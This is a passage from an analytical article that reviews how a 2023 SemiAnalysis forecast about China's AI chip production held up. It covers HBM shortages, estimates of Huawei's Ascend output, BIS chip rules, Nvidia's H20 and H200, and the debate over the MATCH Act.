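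The forecast was right about Huawei's chips but mostly wrong about who would make them. The TSMC dies are also evidence that the controls failed, but the failure was in enforcement, because the dies exceeded BIS's limits. The 2023 article had complained about where BIS set those limits.

### The missing memory

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked DRAM dies, packaged beside an AI processor and connected to it by thousands of short wires. Without HBM, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data.

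By September 2025, according to Patel and colleagues, China had bought 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had supplied 11.4 million of them directly. Seven million arrived in the month between December 2024, when the US announced a ban on HBM exports, and the compliance deadline. SemiAnalysis expected this stock to run out by the end of 2025. It expected CXMT, China's main DRAM maker, to produce only about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. SMIC had spare capacity by then, and with enough memory Huawei could have made more than 5 million. Unless Huawei found more foreign HBM, its output would fall. Patel and colleagues concluded that export controls had been "effective in constraining and limiting Chinese chip production capabilities".

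Two years earlier, Patel and colleagues had written that the controls were "not limiting China's manufacturing capabilities or capacity". They had counted processor wafers but had not considered where the HBM would come from, mentioning it only once, to say that no rule restricted the equipment for making it. An H100 has five stacks of HBM, so the 10 million H100-sized dies a year that they thought SMIC could supply would have needed 50 million stacks, almost four times as many as China had bought by 2025.

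Chinese companies could buy Korean HBM freely when the article came out. Six weeks later, Patel and colleagues reported that these companies had stockpiled millions of units, probably for a new Huawei chip. Memory became a limit because Washington restricted it, so each verdict may have been reasonable under the rules at the time. But the claim that "the cat is already out the bag in terms of capacity" has aged badly, since a later rule about one component was apparently enough to hold back production.

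It is less clear how much of the shortage is due to the controls. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026), in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, estimated that CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025, and would use nearly 30,000 by the end of 2026. They put its HBM yield at about 25 per cent, since only 35 per cent of the dies passed, and only 70 per cent of the stacks made from those dies. They suspected that a lack of equipment was partly responsible. But CXMT had good commercial reasons to favour ordinary DRAM whatever equipment it could buy, because a wafer of ordinary DRAM holds more than three times as many bits and earned better margins during the worldwide memory shortage.

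### Output in 2026

Huawei's output seems to have risen in 2026 after all. Epoch AI's median estimate is 1.5 million Ascends, up from 800,000 in 2025, and it matches a Wall Street Journal report of what Huawei expected to ship. The estimate divides the chips by the memory they use:

| Chip | Source of memory | Units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese and not HBM | 750,000 |
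| 910C | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

SemiAnalysis was close on the number of chips that Chinese HBM could support, although a 950DT needs only four stacks where a 910C needs eight. It underestimated how long the stockpile would last and did not foresee the 950PR. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading language models. Huawei uses the 950PR to read users' prompts, the task that slow memory slows least. A chip can process many words of a prompt each time it reads through its memory, but it has to reread the model repeatedly to write the answer. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reveals long-range Ascend chip roadmap* reported that Huawei had announced the 950PR's memory as in-house HBM. Epoch AI doubts this because the memory in a purported photograph sits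 too far from the processor for HBM.

The forecast looks better when measured in computing power instead of chips. By Epoch AI's measure, a 950 has about half the computing power of an H100. Without the stockpile and the smuggled HBM, Huawei would have made 990,000 chips, equal to about 500,000 H100s. In 2025, its 910Cs alone provided slightly more than that, so foreign memory probably accounts for all of the growth in computing power. Even with that memory, Huawei's 2026 output is equal to 880,000 H100s, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

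All of these figures come from models, and the smuggling estimate is especially speculative. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports lower numbers from Bloomberg's sources, who said Huawei planned to make 600,000 910Cs in 2026, about double the 2025 figure, and up to 1.6 million dies for the whole Ascend line. At two dies per chip, that is up to 800,000 chips, no more than SemiAnalysis had estimated for 2025. The planned doubling also implies that Huawei made only about 300,000 910Cs in 2025, less than half of SemiAnalysis's number.

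There is better evidence that Huawei could not make enough chips. It raised the price of the 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 950DTs, half of what Epoch AI thinks Huawei could make in the year. DeepSeek wanted them for running its models, while leading Chinese labs still trained theirs largely on Nvidia chips.

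Memory may not be the only constraint. In *Cambricon Remains China’s Top AI Chip Startup* (December 2025), TrendForce warned that Cambricon, a smaller rival of Huawei, might fail to triple its output because so many companies wanted SMIC's N+2 capacity. SMIC's newer N+3 process may not help much. In *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026), TechInsights did not consider N+3 viable for data-centre chips, because their dies are much larger and too few would work on such a new process.

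Epoch AI nevertheless believes that Huawei makes the Ascend 950 on N+3. It notes that Huawei shrank the dies from about 665 square millimetres in the 910C to about 400, probably to improve yield. The new dies are still almost four times the size of the phone chip that caused the alarm in 2023. If both are right, Huawei is using a process that would make little commercial sense for a company with access to TSMC. TechInsights thought China might persist with it anyway, out of national pride.

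## How Washington responded and which gaps later rules closed

The article reached general readers within two days, when Tsui (2023) summarised it for the news site Semafor on 14 September 2023. *Have US sanctions failed to hurt China's chip production?* also included the views of people who thought the Huawei phone was overrated. The consultancy Digits to Dollars warned that benchmarks are a poor guide to how a phone performs in daily use, and thought Chinese companies had reached the limit of their technical abilities. Tsui added that TSMC, Intel and Qualcomm still dominated the market. None of these points addresses the article's main complaint, about the tools and chips that China could still buy. SMIC later went on to N+3, so it had not quite reached its limit.

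Ten House Republicans were angrier. In a letter that the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023) published the same day, they told Alan Estevez, the head of BIS, that they were "extremely troubled and perplexed" by its failure to write and enforce effective rules. They wanted the Commerce Department to revoke every licence for SMIC and Huawei and refuse new ones, including for SMIC's older nodes. They also asked for full blocking sanctions, a ban on imports of SMIC's riskier chips, and criminal charges against executives of both companies.

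The ten Republicans thought the phone suggested a violation of the rules, while SemiAnalysis mainly thought the rules were too loose. The Republicans had a reasonable case, though it rests more on the 2020 Huawei rule than on the October 2022 rules. The 2020 rule required a licence for the chip itself, even if SMIC had bought its machines legally. BIS met a small part of the Republicans' demands in May 2024, when it revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licences to sell laptop and phone processors to Huawei.

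Gina Raimondo, whose department includes BIS, was calmer at first, telling the House science committee on 19 September that she had no evidence China could make 7 nm chips "at scale". By 4 October she told a Senate committee that the reports about Huawei were "incredibly disturbing" and that her department needed "different tools" and more resources for enforcement. Whether her September remark was accurate depends on what counts as scale. SemiAnalysis soon estimated SMIC's 7 nm capacity at nearly 20,000 wafers a month, a fifth of what TSMC had reached on its 7 nm process. But even with a yield of 40 per cent, that capacity is enough for more than 50 million phone chips a year.

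### The October 2023 rules for AI chips

BIS issued new rules on 17 October 2023. It dropped the condition on link speed, so the A800 and H800 now needed licences because of their computing power alone. The limit on the score, officially called total processing performance, stayed at 4,800. BIS also added a second measure:

performance density = total processing performance ÷ chip area in square millimetres

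Without the limit on performance density, a company could have divided a powerful design into several smaller chips. An H100 scores about 15,800 on a die of 814 square millimetres. Four chips a quarter of that size would score about 3,950 each, under the limit on total performance, and fast links could join them into something like the original. Each would still have the H100's density of about 19.4 points per square millimetre, so the density limit would still apply.

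A chip now needed a licence if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. BIS would normally refuse that licence for China. A second, lower tier covered chips that scored at least 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters could sell these to China only after notifying BIS and waiting for its answer.

In October 2023 Patel and colleagues called the new chip rules "very strong". They were surprised that BIS had blocked even the L4, a small server chip that they thought weaker than anything China hawks wanted to restrict. They predicted that Nvidia could not design another useful chip for China, even from scratch. They expected that it would have to go back to something like its 2017 V100, and that no chip the rules allowed would run large language models efficiently.

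Nvidia responded with the H20, which performs 148 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 148 × 16 = 2,368. Its die is the same size as the H100's, 814 square millimetres, which gives a density of 2,368 ÷ 814 = 2.9.

| Chip | Score | Density | Under the October 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| H800 | about 15,800 | 19.4 | Blocked |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Blocked |
| L4 | about 1,940 | 6.6 | Blocked, for its density |
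| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | No licence needed |
| V100 | 2,000 | 2.5 | No licence needed |

The H20 was 32 points below the lower tier's 2,400-point threshold. To reach 2,400 points and keep the performance density under 1.6, Nvidia would have needed more than 1,500 square millimetres of silicon, almost twice the area of the largest die a scanner can print.

The prediction was nearly right about computing power. The H20 has only 18 per cent more computing power than the V100 and 15 per cent of the H800's, which makes it a poor chip for training. But BIS had set no limit on memory, and the H20 reads its memory at 4.0 terabytes a second, compared with 3.35 for the H100. Memory speed matters most when a chip is generating a language model's answers, so the H20 can be up to 19 per cent faster than the H100 at this task. SemiAnalysis reported in November 2023 that the H20 would be more than 20 per cent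 faster than the H100 at running language models.

In December 2023 Raimondo warned Nvidia that if it redesigned a chip around the limits to enable AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day". Nvidia could still sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025.

### Chipmaking tools and memory

Patel and colleagues thought the October 2023 changes for chipmaking tools mattered much less. The most important change extended the controls to ASML's NXT:1980i. Foreign-made goods normally fall under American export rules only if American content makes up more than 25 per cent of their value, the de minimis threshold. For immersion scanners with an overlay error between 1.5 and 2.4 nm, BIS cut the threshold to zero, so a single American part was enough to bring a scanner under the rules. They thought ASML would need many years to redesign the 1980i without American technology.

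But the zero threshold applied only to scanners for advanced chips, and ASML told investors that this meant "a handful of fabs". China already had more than 100 fabs built or under construction. ASML expected the rules to affect 10 to 15 per cent of its shipments to China. Patel and colleagues thought this far too lenient, since a company could declare a fab mature, fill it with scanners and convert it later. They expected equipment makers to send over $7 billion of DRAM tools to CXMT, which they believed was building memory that the rules restricted.

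In September 2024 the Dutch government extended its own export licensing to the 1980i and the older 1970i, and ASML began applying to The Hague instead of Washington for licenses to export these machines. The change did not stop the surge in Chinese orders for the 1980i that year.

BIS went further on 2 December 2024. It restricted high-bandwidth memory with a bandwidth above 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every type then in production. It also added 24 kinds of chipmaking equipment and three kinds of software to its controls, and 140 organisations to the Entity List. The memory rule closed a gap and later held back Huawei's output. The equipment rules again exempted Japan and the Netherlands, so Chinese fabs could keep shifting their purchases to suppliers there.

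### Nvidia's return to the Chinese market

The second Trump administration first tightened the chip rules and then loosened them. In April 2025 it told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, and Nvidia warned of up to $5.5 billion in losses on inventory and orders. The administration reversed its decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December President Trump said that Nvidia could also sell the H200 there, with the government taking a 25 per cent share. In January 2026 BIS replaced its presumption of denial for such chips with case-by-case review.

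The H200 has the computing power of an H100, full-speed links and more memory. Washington was therefore willing to license a better chip than the H800, which SemiAnalysis had offered as proof that the controls were failing. But the H800 was close to Nvidia's best chip in 2023, while the H200 was a generation behind its Blackwell chips by 2026. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reported that Nvidia had stopped selling licensed H200s and had told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it earned $2.4 billion there from less advanced chips in its latest quarter.

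Members of both parties in Congress wanted to limit the administration's discretion. Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that senators planned in July to fold three bills into the annual defence bill. One, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, give Congress 30 days to block other licences, and restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Chip Security Act would require location tracking or inventory checks for exported AI chips, to make smuggling harder.

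### The MATCH Act

The bill on chipmaking tools is the *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). Under the version senators introduced in April, the Commerce and State departments would list the machines and factories to restrict, and allies would have 150 days to adopt equivalent controls. If an ally did not, Commerce would have to apply U.S. controls to that country's machines. Any American content in a machine would be enough to trigger those controls, as it was for the 1980i in 2023.

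The bill would address much of SemiAnalysis's complaint about end-use rules. The list would have to include every immersion DUV scanner, and the restriction would apply across China, except at existing fabs that foreign companies own and run. Suppliers would no longer have to rely on a customer's claim to be making 28 nm chips. At companies such as SMIC, Huawei and CXMT, the restrictions would cover every factory they own, so SMIC would gain nothing from a bridge between a restricted fab and an unrestricted one.

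The Senate version also required a licence for servicing, with a policy of refusing it, and counted remote diagnosis, software updates and training as servicing. Restricting servicing could reduce the capacity China already has, which a ban on new sales cannot do. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), Chinese fabs probably have more than 300 DUV machines running. In October 2023 Patel and colleagues thought China should be able to service its own immersion scanners within two years. That now looks premature, since IO+ reports that the usual figure for ASML's service revenue at risk in China is $1 billion to $1.5 billion.

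Both houses' versions leave time for stockpiling. The Senate's allows 150 days, not much less than the six months allies have often taken to match American rules. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days and would expire after five years. Officials who wanted an extension would have to report what they had done to prevent stockpiling, which shows that the drafters knew of the risk.

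On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three bills to the defence bill. Faisal reported that Scott's was the last approval the sponsors needed. By then negotiators had softened the servicing clause so that ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines, rather than being banned outright from doing so. In a Taiwanese press report of 5 December, *美國會推 MATCH Act 擴大晶片設備禁令 歐盟艾司摩爾首當其衝*, 葉 (2026) expected the final vote before the holiday recess.

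The softer clause gives BIS a lot of discretion. If BIS treated requests to service scanners as it had treated toolmakers' earlier applications to supply SMIC, most of the scanners would probably keep running.

### Whether to go further

John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House China committee, told the Dutch newspaper *Het Financieele Dagblad* that China would use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out of the market. According to IO+, FDD Action, an advocacy group that backs the bill, argues that no other part of China's AI supply chain is as easy to control as DUV lithography. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council, and Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, also favour tighter controls on tools. Starting with tools makes sense because an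 imported AI chip adds to China's computing power once, while a lithography scanner can print new chips for many years.

Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology takes the more moderate view that the controls are imperfect but working. The memory shortage supports this, and also suggests that a narrow rule on the right component can do more than restrictions on a long list of machines.

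The Dutch government objects mainly to Washington making the decision for it. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maros Sefcovic, said there that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), which cited POLITICO.

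The cost to Europe could be considerable. China accounts for about 20 per cent of ASML's sales, and JPMorgan estimated that the bill could cut the company's expected revenue for 2028 by 10 per cent. IO+ reported that under new Chinese decrees, a foreign company could face severe punishment for breaking a contract to obey another country's sanctions, so ASML might have to break one country's law to obey the other's.

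ASML has also argued that a blockade would speed up China's own toolmaking and so defeat its purpose, according to 快科技's *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), a Chinese report based on Digitimes. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but it may be right. Moolenaar also expects Chinese machines to replace ASML's eventually, so the two disagree about whether continued sales delay that. Those sales take customers away from Chinese toolmakers, but they also give Chinese engineers machines to study and let SMIC make more chips.

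The scale of Chinese orders for ASML's immersion scanners suggests that no Chinese machine was good enough in 2024. A ban would therefore probably hurt Chinese chipmaking at first. How long the damage lasted would depend on how quickly Chinese companies could build a comparable scanner, and neither side has offered a convincing estimate.

### The twenty suggested limits

Patel and colleagues listed twenty restrictions without advocating any specific one. Comparing later rules with that list gives a rough idea of how far Washington has moved. The table counts only rules aimed at the item itself, not the general end-use test of 2022.

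| Status in December 2026 | Suggested limits |
|---|---|
| Adopted, then loosened (1) | AI chips above 1,000 trillion operations a second |
| Partly adopted (11) | Immersion lithography; servicing; mask-making equipment; measuring equipment; epitaxy (growing crystal layers); dry etching; deposition; ion implantation; parts of machines; design software; joint ventures and investment |
| Proposed (1) | Advanced packaging equipment |
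| Not adopted (7) | Immersion photoresist; masks; polishing equipment; etching gases; deposition chemicals; very fast networking chips; licensing of fast data-link designs |

The October 2023 rule on AI chips was stricter than SemiAnalysis had suggested. A score of 4,800 corresponds to 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers (4,800 ÷ 8). In May 2025, Washington told the three main suppliers of chip design software to stop selling to China, but it lifted the order in July as part of a trade truce. The entry on investment reflects Treasury rules of January 2025, which restrict American money and joint ventures in Chinese chipmaking. The MATCH Act would greatly widen the limits on immersion lithography and servicing, and extend them to tools for making the vertical connections in stacked chips.

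The list of twenty does not include high-bandwidth memory, although in 2025 SemiAnalysis judged it to be the constraint on Huawei's production. The list does include chemicals and gases, but Washington has imposed few restrictions on them. Japanese companies supply much of the world's photoresist, so an American rule would have had little effect without Tokyo's help.

The article may have sharpened the debate, but the overlap between the list and later policy is weak evidence that it influenced the rules. The industry had expected a ban on the A800 and H800 for months before September 2023. Many of the tool controls introduced in October 2023 copied existing Japanese and Dutch rules, in places word for word, as Patel and colleagues themselves noted. For their claims about the phone, the ten Republicans cited *Computerworld* and *The Wall Street Journal*, not SemiAnalysis, and members of Congress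 had been writing to the Commerce Department about SMIC since at least March 2021.
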